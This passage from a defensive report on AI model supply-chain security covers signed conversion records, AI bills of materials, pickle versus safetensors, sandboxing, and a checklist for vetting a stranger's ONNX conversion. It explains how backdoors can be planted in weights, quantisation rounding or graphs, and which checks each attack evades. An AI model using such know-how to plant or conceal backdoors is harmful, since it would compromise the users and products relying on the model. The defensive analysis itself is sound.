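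Checking a random sample of the file doesn't work well either. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks and the user checks k blocks at random, the chance of catching the attack is at most km/N. With ten altered blocks in a million, checking 10,000 gives at most a 10% chance.

Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a record of the source weights, settings, importance matrix, software environment, tokeniser and template. Other people could then repeat the conversion and publish whether they got the same result. For ONNX, the record would presumably also need the exporter's version and every optimisation it applied. An exact match would show that the converter had followed the record, but it would not show that the source was clean. If an attacker had prepared the original weights to become malicious when quantised, anyone who repeated the conversion honestly would produce the same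 malicious file.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials for an AI model is a machine-readable inventory. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* lists six areas it covers: models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. If a popular model turns out to contain a backdoor, a company with good inventories can quickly find which of its products use that model.

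The quality of these inventories depends on the information publishers provide. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool to create inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100. About 73% of the inventories listed a licence and 39% a dataset. The score measures whether fields are filled in, without checking that the entries are true.

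In a draft submitted to an internet standards body, Sharif notes that the two main inventory formats record a model's history without cryptographic verification. An attacker can therefore write a false history. Signing the inventory shows who made the claims, but a user still has to repeat the conversion to confirm that the file came from the stated source.

### Moving to formats that hold only data

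Replacing pickle with safetensors stops the weight file from running code, and building the graph from a trusted library keeps out graph-level backdoors. A model can still come with tampered weights, malicious templates or custom Python files.

Pickle files often stay online after a model moves to safetensors. Kellas and colleagues found that people downloaded repositories with both formats 1.7 billion times a month in early 2025. A user who loads the pickle file, or whose software does so automatically, gets no benefit from the safer copy. In the same study, 21% of popular repositories offered models only as pickle files.

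Newer repositories appear to use pickle less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories (9.3%) created between July 2025 and June 2026. This doesn't show that overall use fell from the 44.9% Kellas and colleagues reported, because their study also included older repositories. One of the newer pickle models still had 7.2 million downloads a month.

### Sandboxes and fixed versions

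A sandbox for an untrusted model should contain no passwords or access keys, allow no outgoing network connections, and give access only to the files the model needs. Malicious code may still run, but it has nothing valuable to steal and cannot send data out. Qin and colleagues loaded suspect PyTorch files in an isolated container (a restricted environment for running a program) to find out whether those files used pickle.

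The user has to keep the model in the sandbox after loading it, because some attacks act only during inference or outside a test environment. The protection also depends on the sandbox having no flaw that lets code escape.

Isolation doesn't correct the model's answers. If a backdoored model writes a web page with a malicious script, the page leaves the sandbox as ordinary output. A model that uses tools is harder to isolate because it needs access to other systems. The user can limit each tool, for example by allowing web requests only to approved addresses.

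Pinning a model to one commit hash protects the user from later changes like those the Mir2k account made, but preserves anything harmful already in that version. The user should also pin any custom code, but keep installing security updates for the loader and runtime.

### Checking a stranger's ONNX conversion

Suppose a developer publishes a language model as signed safetensors files, and a standard library contains the code for its architecture. A stranger has converted the model to ONNX without quantising it. A team wants to use the conversion and checks it in this order:

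| Check | What the team learns or gains | Attacks still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the version and open it in a sandbox | The files can't change later, and malicious code can do little harm | Any tampering already in the files |
| Verify the signatures | The developer's original weights are authentic; any signature on the conversion identifies only the stranger | Any tampering during conversion |
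| Remove scripts, refuse custom operator libraries and check all file paths | The model can't bring its own code or read files outside its folder | Tampered weights, graph or template; bugs in the loader |
| Compare the tensors with the developer's | The stranger didn't alter the stored weights | Backdoors or data leaks in the graph; a malicious template |
| Compare the graph with the team's own export | The stranger added no operators or constants | A malicious template, tokeniser or setting; a malicious exporter |
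| Compare the template, tokeniser and settings with the developer's | The stranger made no harmful change there | A backdoor from the developer; a malicious exporter or compiler |
| Test the compiled model | It works on the test inputs | Any backdoor whose trigger the tests don't include |

Before comparing the tensors, the team may have to reverse changes made by an exporter, which can swap a matrix's rows and columns or merge two tensors. The numbers should then match exactly. If the stranger had quantised the model, almost every number would differ. The team would then have to repeat the quantisation, because an attacker can plant a backdoor by choosing which weights to round up and which to round down.

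Before comparing the graphs, the team makes its own ONNX export from the developer's signed weights and trusted code. It can use that export and discard the stranger's file, without having to explain every difference between the two graphs. The team still has to trust the developer, the exporter and the compiler, and should keep the model isolated while using it.
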